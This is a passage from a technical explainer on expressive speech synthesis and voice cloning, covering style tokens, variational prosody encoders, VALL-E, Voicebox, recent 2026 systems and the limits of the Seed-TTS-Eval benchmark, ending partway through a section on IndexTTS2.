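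The team had 147 hours of audiobooks read by one professional, Catherine Byers, in a lively storytelling manner with different voices for the characters. The data had no labels marking sentences as excited, calm or hurried. A Tacotron trained on such recordings tends towards an average delivery, and its pitch may sink towards the end of every sentence. Adding labels by hand would be expensive. *Style Tokens* (Wang, Stanton and colleagues, 2018) argues that it would also be unreliable, because raters often disagree about style and there is no objective measure of the right one.

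### Compressing a recording into a prosody vector

In *Towards End-to-End Prosody Transfer for Expressive Speech Synthesis with Tacotron*, Skerry-Ryan, Battenberg and colleagues (2018) define prosody as the differences between recordings that remain once the phonemes, the speaker and the recording conditions are known. Their model learns prosody by a similar process of elimination.

Google's researchers added a reference encoder to Tacotron, a network that turns a recording of any length into a prosody vector of 128 numbers. The encoder passes the recording's mel spectrogram through six layers, each of which halves the resolution in time and frequency. With frames 12.5 milliseconds apart, a four-second recording shrinks from 320 frames to five steps. A recurrent layer then processes these steps in order, and its final state yields the prosody vector. Tacotron receives this vector and a speaker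 embedding with every phoneme.

During training, the reference is the recording that the model has to reproduce, as in Jia and colleagues' system. The vector therefore helps mainly by supplying what the text and the speaker's identity don't determine, such as pitch movements and pauses. This training requires no style labels, but the vector has to be small, or the model could pass the whole recording through it.

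The extended model beat ordinary Tacotron in an ABX test of prosody, scored from −3 to 3. Its margin was 1.61 points when the reference recordings were Byers's own and 1.47 when they came from speakers absent from the training data. A version trained on 44 speakers won by 0.87 to 1.31 points.

The method works best when the new sentence resembles the reference. In *Expressive Speech Synthesis with Tacotron*, a blog post about both papers, Wang and Skerry-Ryan (2018) give the example of transferring the delivery of "For the first time in her life she had been danced tired" to "For the last time in his life he had been handily embarrassed". The fine timing in the vector does not fit the words of a very different sentence.

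### A bank of style tokens

Wang and colleagues addressed this by putting a bank of style tokens between the reference encoder and the rest of the model. Each style token is a list of 256 numbers that starts out random and is adjusted during training along with the rest of the model. Most experiments used ten tokens, shared by all the recordings. *Uncovering Latent Style Factors for Expressive Speech Synthesis* (2017) had already used tokens, but its model selected them from one moment of speech at a time, so they captured mostly local changes in pitch.

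An attention mechanism compares the reference encoder's output with each token and gives each a score, u. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and adds up the tokens t in those proportions:

a_k = exp(u_k) / (exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_10))

s = a_1 × t_1 + a_2 × t_2 + … + a_10 × t_10

The model adds the result, the style vector s, to its representation of every phoneme. Because s is always a blend of the same ten tokens, it can contain much less information about a recording's exact timing.

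Suppose there are only three tokens, each made of two numbers: A = (1, 0) speeds speech up, B = (0, 1) makes it livelier, and C = (−1, −1) makes it slow and calm. If a recording gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The user can also set the weights by hand, without a recording.

| Setting | Weights for A, B, C | Style vector |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the recording | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.58, 0.15) |
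| Select A | 0.3, 0, 0 | (0.3, 0) |
| Scale A up | 0.5, 0, 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| Reverse A | −0.3, 0, 0 | (−0.3, 0) |
| Mix A and B | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | (0.3, 0.3) |

In a real model no single number stands for speed, but the controls work the same way. Wang and colleagues found one token that lowered the overall pitch, one that made the pitch fall over the course of a sentence and one that sped up the speech. Each had a similar effect on two unrelated sentences. Scaling a token up strengthened its effect. A negative weight reversed the effect, making fast speech slow or animated speech calm, even though training never produces negative weights. Large values could make the speech unintelligible. Users could also apply different tokens to different parts of a sentence.

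### New text, background noise and other speakers

To test style transfer to unrelated text, Wang and colleagues had the models speak a 258-character passage in the style of reference recordings whose texts had 10, 96 and 321 characters. The token model handled all three references. The model with Skerry-Ryan's direct prosody vector failed on the two shorter ones because it compressed the passage to fit the reference's duration. With the longest reference, it spoke the whole passage, but some words were hard to understand.

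Listeners compared the style-token model with ordinary Tacotron on 60 audiobook sentences. With one reference clip, 41 per cent of judgements favoured the style-token model and 33 per cent favoured Tacotron. With another, the split was 45 to 33. The rest were neutral. The lead is modest, and listeners gave only a preference; they did not identify a style or an emotion. In *An Overview of Affective Speech Synthesis and Conversion* (2022), Triantafyllopoulos, Schuller and colleagues observe that papers on expressive speech tend not to evaluate emotional content.

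Wang and colleagues tested style tokens on noisy data by adding music, background noise and echo to between 50 and 95 per cent of a clean collection of recordings. As the share of noisy recordings rose, ordinary Tacotron's mean opinion score fell from 2.8 to 1.4. In the token model, some tokens represented the different kinds of noise and others produced clean speech. When the researchers picked a clean token by ear, the model scored about 4.0 at every noise level, the same as ordinary Tacotron trained on clean recordings. The noisier collections required 20 tokens instead of ten.

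The Google researchers also trained a model with 1,024 tokens on 68 hours of TED talks by about 439 speakers, without speaker labels. Different tokens produced different people's voices. A simple classifier using the style vector picked the right speaker out of 431 in 75 per cent of cases, slightly more often than when using a standard representation designed for recognising speakers.

Style tokens capture whatever varies in the training data and isn't supplied to the model in some other way. That is mostly delivery when one narrator records in a studio, but it also includes differences in voice and acoustics when the recordings come from hundreds of speakers in different halls.

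### Leaks, and tokens without a fixed meaning

A style vector can therefore carry traits of the reference speaker's voice into the output along with the style. Skerry-Ryan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the 44 speakers in their model, then gave it speech in which one speaker's voice was supposed to copy another's prosody. The classifier identified the reference speaker 61 per cent of the time and the intended speaker only 21 per cent. The researchers thought the samples sounded much more like the intended speaker, so the classifier's results probably overstate the problem. But the vector did copy pitch in absolute terms, so a woman's voice guided by a man's recording sounded like a woman imitating somebody with a deeper voice.

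The style vector can also carry words from the reference recording. *Unsupervised Style and Content Separation by Minimizing Mutual Information for Speech Synthesis* (Hu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to using the same recording as both reference and target in training, which lets the model take some of the words from the style vector and neglect the text. When a user later supplies a reference with different words, parts of the requested sentence may go missing. Hu and colleagues tested their own version of the token model on 100 mismatched pairs of text and reference. The word error rate was 36 per cent with ten tokens and 50 per cent with 50, compared with 8 per cent when their speech recogniser was run on real speech.

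Wang and colleagues concluded that their style vectors were free of text content. As evidence, they cited a test in which the model spoke English in the voice of a Spanish speaker, with a word error rate of 19 per cent against 56 per cent for a conventional multi-speaker model. But the conventional model had largely failed, so a better result than that does not rule out some leakage of text content into the style vectors.

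The other weakness is that a token has no guaranteed meaning. Somebody has to listen to each one to find out what it does, and it may do several things at once. A low-pitched token can also slow the speech, because the low-pitched speech in the recordings was also slower. Dai, Gong and colleagues (2021) reproduced the model in *Information Sieve* and found that it often gave all its tokens nearly equal weight, which made it hard to tell what any of them did. Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found in *Hierarchical Generative Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis* that some settings produced unnatural speech, such as a tremolo at the end of the sentence when one token had a weight of −0.1.

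### Repairs and their cost

An obvious way to reduce leakage is to let less information through. Skerry-Ryan and colleagues had found that a larger vector copied the reference more faithfully, and they expected a smaller one to preserve the speaker's identity better. Dai and colleagues report that shrinking the vector made the audio worse. They instead kept one in every 32 time steps of the reference encoder's output and repeated it to fill the gap. On one narrator's recordings, this cut the word error rate from 29 to 11 per cent, and the naturalness score rose from 3.54 to 3.82, largely because fewer words were missing or repeated.

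Hu and colleagues kept the size unchanged and penalised the leak directly. A second network estimates how much the style vector reveals about the text, and the TTS model learns to reduce that estimate. With ten tokens, the word error rate on VCTK fell from 36 to 20 per cent. Training is more complicated because it alternates between the two networks and requires a pretrained text encoder. *InstructTTS* (2023) applies the same kind of penalty to information about the speaker as well, and a later section describes how IndexTTS2 separates voice from emotion.

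Variational autoencoders, which Hodari and colleagues used for pitch alone, put a price on information. For each number in the style vector, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model receives a random value drawn from that range. Training adds a charge for departing from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1:

charge = ½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every recording, the penalty is zero and the number carries no information. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits). The model should incur this penalty only if the number improves the reconstruction by more than that amount.

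Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning latent representations for style control and transfer in end-to-end speech synthesis*, extended Tacotron 2 with a variational encoder that represents style as 32 numbers. Some of the numbers controlled a single property, such as pitch height or speaking rate. Listeners found the model's speech closer to the reference style than a style token model's, particularly when the text was unrelated to the reference recording. Training was fragile because the KL loss, which penalizes the encoder for straying from a fixed distribution, tended to drop to zero early on. The style vector then carried no information. To prevent this, the researchers had to give the loss almost no weight at first, raise the weight gradually and apply the loss only once every few hundred steps.

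Hsu and colleagues grouped the possible styles into ten clusters, so that one might hold clean recordings and another noisy ones. For two speakers whose training recordings were all noisy, their model scored 4.25 for naturalness, compared with 3.55 for a plain variational model and 3.32 for style tokens. The comparison may understate how well style tokens can perform, since the researchers used only the cleanest token and acknowledge that a combination might have done better.

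In *Effective Use of Variational Embedding Capacity in Expressive End-to-End Speech Synthesis*, Battenberg, Mariooryad and colleagues (2019) measured the trade-offs in choosing the limit. Their system, Capacitron, adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average information in the vector below a set limit. Likeness in the table is listeners' rating, from −3 to 3, of how much closer the output was to the reference's prosody than ordinary Tacotron's output was.

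| | 10 nats | 50 nats | 100 nats | 300 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness, same text as reference | 0.19 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.63 |
| Likeness, different text | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| Naturalness, different text | 4.40 | 4.03 | 3.25 | 2.73 |
| Likeness, different text, encoder given transcript | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Naturalness, different text, encoder given transcript | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 4.16 |

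The first three rows show that storing more information in the vector copies a sentence more closely but makes the vector useless for other sentences. The last two rows show that much of this damage was avoidable. Battenberg and colleagues suggest that an encoder without the transcript uses part of the vector to record the utterance's length, which then conflicts with new text, and that an encoder given the transcript does this less.

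Telling the encoder who was speaking helped in the same way. When the model copied one speaker's prosody into another's voice, a classifier recognised the intended speaker 95.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as in real recordings (96.9 per cent). But likeness to the reference rose by only 0.44, compared with 0.87 or more for Skerry-Ryan's leakier model. The experiments used different speakers, but keeping the voice intact seems to mean copying less of the delivery.

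### Amazon's newscaster voice

A company that knows which style it wants can label it. Prateek, Łajszczak and colleagues (2019), in *In Other News*, built a newsreading voice for Amazon from about 20 hours of neutral speech and about four hours of newscaster-style speech by the same voice actor. They labelled one style (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). As in speaker adaptation, the model needed the extra recordings only to learn what was different, in this case the newsreading style. Training a model from scratch would have required about 15 hours of recordings for each new style.

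The researchers had decided against learned styles because models that used them needed a lot of data, trained slowly, and required somebody to choose the style numbers for every sentence. Learned styles also seemed unnecessary for newsreading, in which pitch varied only slightly more than in neutral speech.

Ten expert listeners rated how suitable each voice was for news, from 0 to 100. Speech joined from recorded pieces scored 28, the neutral neural voice 42, the news voice 68 and real recordings 92. Adding a language model's representation of each word in context raised the news voice to 72, so that it closed 61 per cent of the gap between the neutral neural voice and the recordings. Amazon's *Varying speaking styles with neural text-to-speech* reports a separate, larger test in which listeners also preferred the news voice.

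The neutral system had no news recordings to learn from, so these scores reflect the combined value of the extra data and the label. The test didn't include tokens, so it doesn't show that a label works better than they do. The label guarantees what the user gets, but only for the style that the actor recorded, so adding a bedtime-story voice would require another few hours in the studio.

### What remains in 2025 and 2026

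Speech synthesis systems still use style vectors computed from recordings. *GSA-TTS* (2025) computes one for each word of the reference recording and uses attention to combine them into a single vector for the whole clip. Google's method also takes a weighted combination of vectors, but draws them from a fixed bank learned in training.

Written descriptions can avoid the problem of unnamed tokens. *InstructTTS* learns to produce similar vectors for a description of a style and a recording in that style, and *HiStyle* (2025) predicts a style vector from a text prompt. *Borderless Long Speech Synthesis* (2026) argues that mixed states, such as a tearful laugh or a sarcastic compliment, are hard to capture with fixed labels but easy to describe in words. Its annotations cover the scene, the sentence and the individual speech sound, so the style can change within an utterance. Two other 2026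 papers, *Edit Who Speaks, Control How They Speak* and *Unlocking Fine-Grained and Within-Utterance Speaking Style Control in Text-to-Speech Models*, still cite *Style Tokens* but also aim at control within an utterance. Google's original method applied a single style vector throughout unless a user intervened.

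## Cloning a voice from three seconds: VALL-E and its successors

Speaker embeddings and style vectors compress a reference recording into a few hundred numbers at most, and the TTS model never receives what those numbers leave out. In January 2023, researchers at Microsoft introduced VALL-E, which skips this step. It turns the recording into a string of symbols and generates speech as a language model generates text, by predicting the next symbol from those before it. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that three seconds of a stranger's speech were enough to copy the voice.

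### Speech as a string of tokens

A language model picks each piece of text from a fixed vocabulary. Raw audio is hard to model this way, because one second contains 24,000 values and each can take any of 65,536 levels. VALL-E therefore uses EnCodec, a neural audio codec designed to compress sound for transmission. EnCodec turns every 320 audio values into one list of numbers, called a frame, so a second of audio becomes 75 frames. It then replaces each frame with eight codec tokens.

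A codebook is a stored inventory of typical lists, and a token is the number of an entry in it. A single codebook would have to be enormous to match every possible frame closely. Residual vector quantisation uses several small codebooks in turn, and each one describes what the previous ones missed:

r₀ = x, then rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ − qᵢ(rᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the frame, qᵢ(r) is the entry in codebook i closest to r, and rᵢ is the remainder. Suppose a frame is a single number, 68. The first codebook contains 0, 50 and 100, so the software picks 50, leaving 18. The second contains −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, so the software picks 20, leaving −2. A third codebook with finer entries contains −2. To decode the frame, the software adds 50 + 20 − 2 and gets 68.

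Each of EnCodec's eight codebooks has 1,024 entries. Together they store only 8,192 entries but can describe 1,024⁸ different frames, or about 10²⁴. Choosing one entry out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The rest of the arithmetic follows:

- One second is 75 × 8 = 600 tokens, or 6,000 bits.
- A three-second sample is 3 × 600 = 1,800 tokens.
- The uncompressed audio takes 24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits a second, 64 times as much.

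The first codebook matters most. According to Wang and colleagues, early tokens recover broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and later ones add fine acoustic detail.

### Two models for eight codebooks

VALL-E splits token generation between two models, because generating every token in order would take 6,000 steps for ten seconds of speech. One model generates the first codebook's tokens one frame at a time, in 750 steps. The other fills in the remaining seven codebooks, each in a single pass over the whole utterance.

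Write x for the phonemes, S for the sample's tokens and C for the tokens to generate. C_j is the row of tokens from codebook j, and c_t is the first-codebook token at frame t. The probability of the whole utterance is then

P(C | x, S) = ∏ₜ P(c_t | c₁, …, c_t₋₁, S₁, x) × ∏ⱼ₌₂…₈ P(C_j | C₁, …, C_j₋₁, S, x)

The first product runs over time and the second over codebooks. For each codebook in the second product, the model predicts all the frames at once.

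The division also avoids the need to predict the utterance's length in advance, which is hard for an unfamiliar speaker because people speak at very different speeds. The step-by-step model generates frames until it produces an end signal, and this sets the number of frames the parallel model has to fill.

### Cloning by continuation

To clone a voice, the user supplies a sample and its transcript. The software places the sample's phonemes before those of the new sentence and starts the audio sequence with the sample's tokens. The first model then continues the sequence as if the sample and the new sentence were a single recording.

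The first model, at least, needed no special training for this. It learned to predict the next token in stretches of audiobook lasting 10 to 20 seconds, so every opening portion of a stretch served as a prompt for the rest. The reader, the mood and the room rarely change within a stretch. Tokens that match the voice, mood and echo so far are therefore more probable, and the model reproduces all three without needing labels for them. By contrast, training pushed the verification encoder of Jia and colleagues to ignore mood and room.

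When Wang and colleagues withheld the voice sample from the first model but not the second, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the word error rate stayed at 5.9 per cent. In a separate test, they gave the second model the correct first-codebook tokens, and adding the sample raised similarity from 0.541 to 0.732.

The evidence that VALL-E preserves mood and acoustics is more limited, because the researchers provide audio examples but no listener scores. They took samples from a collection of speech in five emotions and report that VALL-E kept the emotion. They also report that it reproduced echo where an older system gave clean speech. This copying is a drawback for a user who wants only the voice from an angry, echoing sample.

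### Training data and first results

VALL-E learned from LibriLight, which contains 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. Earlier systems had used at most about 600 hours. LibriLight has no transcripts, so the researchers transcribed it with a speech recogniser and accepted the errors.

They compared VALL-E with YourTTS, an earlier system based on speaker embeddings, using three-second samples. Listeners rated likeness from 1 to 5.

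| | YourTTS | VALL-E | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, LibriSpeech | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Speaker similarity, LibriSpeech | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| Likeness, LibriSpeech | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| Likeness, VCTK | 3.70 | 3.81 | 4.29 |

Listeners directly compared the naturalness of VALL-E's speech with that of real recordings on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred the real recordings by 0.17 on LibriSpeech and had no significant preference on VCTK. The panels were small, with six people rating likeness and twelve rating naturalness, and they heard one sentence from each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 60 VCTK speakers.

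VALL-E trained on far more data than YourTTS, so we can't tell how much of its lead on LibriSpeech came from the new method and how much from the extra data. Its lead on VCTK was much smaller, partly because YourTTS had trained on most of those speakers and partly because VCTK contains many accents that are rare in the audiobooks VALL-E trained on. Lengthening the voice sample from three seconds to ten raised VALL-E's speaker similarity on VCTK from 0.382 to 0.484.

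Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E slurred, skipped or repeated words, because nothing forced it to work through the phonemes in order. *VALL-E R* (2024) addresses this with monotonic alignment, which lets the model move only forwards through the text.

### VALL-E 2 and the claim of human parity

In 2024 Microsoft researchers traced much of the instability to the way VALL-E chose its tokens. If the model always takes the most probable token, it can go on producing silence indefinitely. If it draws from all the tokens in proportion to their probability, as VALL-E did, it occasionally picks a bad one. A compromise called nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, but the model can still get stuck in a loop.

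*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of sampling. The system first draws a token by nucleus sampling, then checks how often that token occurs among the last ten. If it makes up more than a tenth of them, the system discards it and draws again from the full distribution. This gets the system out of loops and adds almost no computation.

The second change shortens the sequence by having the first model predict several frames per step. Grouping two frames halved the number of steps and left the word error rate on LibriSpeech at 1.5 per cent, but grouping eight raised it to 4.2 per cent.

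The researchers retrained VALL-E on the same 50,000 hours of audiobooks as VALL-E 2 to make the comparison fair. With one attempt per sentence and another recording of the speaker as the voice sample, the error rate was 3.1 per cent for VALL-E, 1.5 per cent for VALL-E 2 and 1.6 per cent for real speech. The sampling change accounts for this improvement, since VALL-E 2 reached 1.5 per cent without grouping.

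Chen and colleagues describe VALL-E 2 as the first system of its kind to reach human parity, by which they mean that it matched or beat real recordings on word error rate, naturalness in direct comparison and listeners' ratings of likeness to the sample. Twenty listeners judged one sentence for each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 60 VCTK speakers.

On LibriSpeech, listeners rated VALL-E 2's clones 0.033 points above real recordings for naturalness, a negligible difference. For likeness, the clones scored 4.61, while real recordings of the same people scored 4.13. A clone can't sound more like a person than the person does, so the likeness rating must include something besides identity. Listeners compared each recording with the voice sample used for cloning. VALL-E 2 continues that sample's mood and acoustics, while another real recording of the same reader may differ in both.

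The VCTK results support the claim less well. With a three-second sample, listeners scored the clones 4.42 for likeness and the real recordings 4.47. With ten seconds, the scores were 3.95 and 4.74. VALL-E 2's automatic similarity score rose from 0.447 to 0.558 with the longer sample, even though listeners rated the clones lower. The word error rate with a three-second sample was 0.9 per cent, against 0.3 for real speech. It dropped to zero only when the software generated five versions and chose the best by the same automatic measures.

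Software measurements still showed a gap in voice similarity on LibriSpeech, where real recordings scored 0.779 and VALL-E 2 scored 0.643. Passing the real recordings through the codec lowered their score to 0.715, so compression alone accounted for almost half of the gap. Chen and colleagues limit their claim of parity to these two collections. Parity in such a test doesn't establish whether listeners would accept a clone as the voice of someone they know, which a later section examines. Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 as a research project.

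### Flow matching: filling a gap in a recording

Meta's Voicebox, from June 2023, clones voices without codec tokens or step-by-step generation. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained the model to fill in a hidden stretch of a recording's mel spectrogram, using the surrounding audio and the full text. For cloning, the voice sample serves as the surrounding audio and the new sentence is the gap. The generated speech has to match the sample, so voice, mood and acoustics carry over for the same reason as in VALL-E.

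The model fills the gap by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Let x₀ be random noise and x₁ the real spectrogram. Training picks a random time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

On this straight path from noise to speech, the direction of travel is always x₁ − x₀. The network v receives the mixture, the time, the audible context a and the text y, and learns to predict that direction:

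L = average of ‖v(x_t, t, a, y) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

The average is taken over recordings, noise and times. If a single spectrogram value is −1 in the noise and 3 in the real recording, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the correct output is 3 − (−1) = 4. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), which is about making such models unable to copy particular people, writes the loss with a mask that selects the hidden frames.

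To produce speech, the software starts with noise in the gap, uses the network to compute a direction, moves a small distance that way and repeats. More steps give a more accurate result but take longer.

The loss is a squared error, the same kind that made older models predict 180 hertz when the real recordings had 240 or 120. Averaging does less harm here because it applies only to the next small move. Suppose the noise values are scattered evenly around 180. A start at 190 says little about which recording the path will reach, so the first move is towards the middle. As t grows, a value above 180 is more and more likely to be heading for 240, so the predicted direction turns upwards and the path ends at 240. A start at 170 ends at 120 in the same way, so the model produces both readings instead of their average.

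Voicebox had a word error rate of 1.9 per cent and a speaker similarity of 0.681, against VALL-E's 5.9 per cent and 0.580, and was up to 20 times faster. This comparison is fairer than the one between VALL-E and YourTTS, because Voicebox and VALL-E both learned from about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. Voicebox can also use audio that comes after the gap it is filling, so an editor can replace one word in the middle of a recording or regenerate a passage spoiled by noise.

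Like other parallel models, Voicebox needs the length of each phoneme in advance, so a separate model predicts it in frames. *F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) removed that model, following the earlier E2 TTS. Both systems pad the text with filler symbols until it is as long as the spectrogram, so "Hi" over six frames becomes H, i and four fillers, and the network determines where each sound belongs. E2 TTS sometimes failed at this, and F5-TTS made the matching more reliable by first passing the text through a few separate layers.

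F5-TTS still requires a total length for the speech, which it estimates from the sample. If 40 characters take three seconds in the sample, 80 characters of new text get six. A slow sample therefore produces slow speech, but the user can change the pace by entering a different length.

F5-TTS has another control, called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts one direction with the sample and text (v_c) and another without them (v₀), and the software exaggerates the difference:

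v = v_c + α × (v_c − v₀)

A larger α makes the speech follow the sample and text more closely but reduces variety. It also doubles the computation, since the network has to run twice.

### The systems of 2026

Newer systems mix the two methods and use far more data. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS was trained on over five million hours of speech in ten languages, according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). One version uses 12.5 frames a second and 16 codebooks of 2,048 entries each, which comes to 200 tokens and 2,200 bits a second, about a third of VALL-E's figures. The first codebook mainly represents content, and the other 15 represent acoustic detail. The model generates all 16 tokens for a frame before moving to the next, so the smaller Qwen3-TTS model can start producing audio after 97 milliseconds. VALL-E had to generate the first codebook's tokens for the whole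 sentence before it could generate the rest.

Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from a speaker embedding, which is quick, or from a speech sample and its transcript, as VALL-E does. The second method preserves more of the person's prosody.

The social media company Xiaohongshu and Shanghai Jiao Tong University built dots.tts, which generates speech step by step but without codec tokens. In the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026), Lian, Li and colleagues argue that a limited set of tokens restricts what a model can express. At each step a language model plans the next 0.16 seconds of speech, and a flow-matching network produces them as unrounded numbers. A codec corrects small errors by rounding each value to the nearest valid entry, but without that rounding, dots.tts carries every error into the next step. The developers reduce the build-up by giving the language model only a summary of the sound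 so far and by training the flow-matching network to recover from its own mistakes.

ByteDance's *TTSonic* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates delivery from voice. It uses 25 tokens a second from one codebook of 16,384 entries, or only 350 bits a second. It trains the tokens on speech recognition so that they hold words and prosody but little of the speaker's voice. A flow-matching network adds the voice from a speaker embedding and, if the user wants a closer copy, from the sample's spectrogram.

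### Does Seed-TTS-Eval still separate systems?

All three teams report results on Seed-TTS-Eval, which ByteDance introduced in 2024. In this test, a system receives a voice sample of about three seconds and reads a new sentence in that voice. The test has 1,088 English and 2,020 Chinese items, plus a set of hard Chinese sentences. Software measures the word or character error rate and how similar the voice is to the sample.

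Zhang and colleagues collected scores for 15 systems. The table lists some of them, including CosyVoice 3, a hybrid system of the kind introduced earlier, and Auk, which also edits speech.

| | English errors | English similarity | Chinese errors | Chinese similarity | Hard Chinese errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.14% | 0.734 | 1.26% | 0.755 | – |
| F5-TTS | 2.00% | 0.647 | 1.52% | 0.741 | 8.67% |
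| CosyVoice 3 | 2.22% | 0.720 | 1.12% | 0.781 | 5.83% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.23% | 0.717 | 1.22% | 0.770 | 6.76% |
| dots.tts | 1.34% | 0.768 | 0.96% | 0.805 | 6.46% |
| Auk | 1.02% | 0.788 | 1.02% | 0.814 | 5.91% |
| TTSonic | 1.66% | 0.717 | 0.78% | 0.784 | 5.64% |

Ten of the 15 systems have lower English error rates than the real recordings. Some of the errors are the recogniser's own, since ordinary people on ordinary microphones are harder to transcribe than a clear synthetic voice. Once a system's error rate is below that of the human recordings, a further drop mostly means that its speech suits the recogniser better. The *dots.tts Technical Report* calls intelligibility on standard read speech largely solved.

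The differences among the leaders are also tiny. If the English sentences average ten words, the gap between Qwen3-TTS and dots.tts is about 12 words over the whole test. Reports can differ by much more on the same system. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* gives CosyVoice 3 an English error rate of 1.45 per cent instead of 2.22, and a Chinese rate of 0.71 instead of 1.12, perhaps because the two teams took figures for different versions. At 0.71, CosyVoice 3 would have the fewest Chinese errors in the table.

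Similarity scores vary more between systems, from 0.647 to 0.788 in English. They still separate F5-TTS from dots.tts, and in the comparison described earlier they matched listeners' rankings better than error rates did. But five systems now score higher than real recordings of the same person. As with VALL-E 2's likeness ratings, a system may gain those extra points by copying the sample's mood and the sound of its microphone.

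The benchmark can therefore still identify a weak system, but it can't rank the best ones. TTSonic has the fewest Chinese errors but falls below the human score for English similarity. The hard Chinese sentences separate systems better, with error rates from 5.64 to 14.14 per cent.

EmergentTTS-Eval, which tests emotion, questions, foreign words and difficult pronunciation, shows larger differences between these systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judges each system's speech against that of an OpenAI model. The *dots.tts Technical Report* gives win rates of 49 per cent for dots.tts, 43 for Qwen3-TTS and 15 for F5-TTS, although their English error rates on Seed-TTS-Eval are within 0.8 points of one another. Gemini is an imperfect judge of expressive speech, but the 34-point gap between dots.tts and F5-TTS is unlikely to be noise.

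Pursuing low error rates may make speech less expressive. When the dots.tts team trained their model to correct its own mistakes, its error rate on a set of hard English sentences fell from 5.99 to 4.49 per cent, but its win rate for emotion also fell, from 73 to 64 per cent.

### Speaking a language the person never recorded

A cloned voice can read text in a language that isn't in the sample, as film dubbing requires. A system that continues the sample may carry over the speaker's accent or pronounce the new text by the rules of the old language. VALL-E X, a 2023 extension of VALL-E, added a token that identifies the language. Voicebox handled six languages, with an average error rate of 5.2 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for YourTTS, and a similarity score of 0.481, compared with 0.335.

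Accuracy still depends heavily on the pair of languages. When Qwen3-TTS cloned voices from Chinese samples, it made errors in 2.8 per cent of English words, 4.8 per cent of Korean characters and 8.4 per cent of Japanese characters. CosyVoice 3 did much worse in Korean, with 14.4 per cent of characters wrong, but better in Japanese.

A model can copy a voice well and still get the words wrong. With English voice samples and Chinese text, dots.tts and TTSonic had almost identical similarity scores, 0.746 and 0.745, but their error rates were 10.9 and 3.4 per cent respectively. In a separate test of 24 languages, dots.tts had the best average similarity. Its similarity score in Arabic was high, at 0.79, but it got 36 per cent of the words wrong. Its developers attribute this to using ordinary spelling instead of phonemes as input, which requires far more recordings per language than they had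 for Arabic or Hindi.

None of these scores measures accent. A speech recogniser may transcribe heavily accented Korean perfectly, and similarity software compares voices without measuring how foreign the pronunciation would sound to a native speaker.

### Noisy samples and skipped words

VALL-E copies the room's acoustics along with the voice, which is a problem when the only sample comes from a street or a bad phone line. TTSonic can produce clean speech from such a sample. On recordings with added background noise, Zhang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.369 for TTSonic and 0.299 for CosyVoice 3, with error rates of 1.45 and 1.90 per cent. The words were clear, but both similarity scores are far below the 0.72 that each system reached with the English samples of Seed-TTS-Eval. The recordings differ, so noise may not explain the whole drop.

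Skipped and repeated words have become rarer since VALL-E, but an average error rate does not show how they are distributed. In 1,000 ten-word sentences, an error rate of 1.2 per cent means 120 wrong words, which could be one slip in each of 120 sentences or 12 sentences lost completely. An audiobook publisher might tolerate the scattered slips but would have to find and redo the lost sentences.

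Systems tend to repeat or omit passages when they read long texts. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes a test on 100 texts of 200 to 2,000 words, in which VibeVoice, an open model, had an error rate of 22.6 per cent in Chinese but 1.8 per cent in English. The version of Qwen3-TTS with 12.5 frames a second was more accurate than the version with 25 on short sentences, but made more errors on long texts.

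Step-by-step models also have trouble with very short texts. Pavlov, Abdurazakov and Bakashov (2026) found in *GEPARD* that these models tend to skip inputs of only one or two words or run on without stopping. Their model is meant for live conversation, where replies such as "yes" and "thank you" are common, and they reduce the problem by repeating the words in the model's input.

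## Controlling emotion and emphasis separately from the voice: IndexTTS2

A system that clones a voice by continuing a sample also copies the sample's mood, so a calm sample tends to produce calm speech even when the text is a cry for help. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, measured this effect in Qwen3-TTS by changing only the sample and keeping the text and speaker the same. Listeners preferred the speech made from an expressive sample in 75.7 per cent of comparisons and the speech made from a flat one in 19.2 per cent.

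An audiobook publisher may have hours of a narrator's calm reading but no recording of her shouting. IndexTTS2, from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, therefore accepts two recordings, one for the voice and one for the emotion. The emotion recording can come from a different person.

### Two recordings, two vectors

*IndexTTS2* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks that run in sequence. The first generates tokens one at a time, which encode pronunciation and delivery but little of the speaker's voice. A flow-matching network turns the tokens into a mel spectrogram, taking the timbre from the voice recording. A vocoder then produces the waveform.

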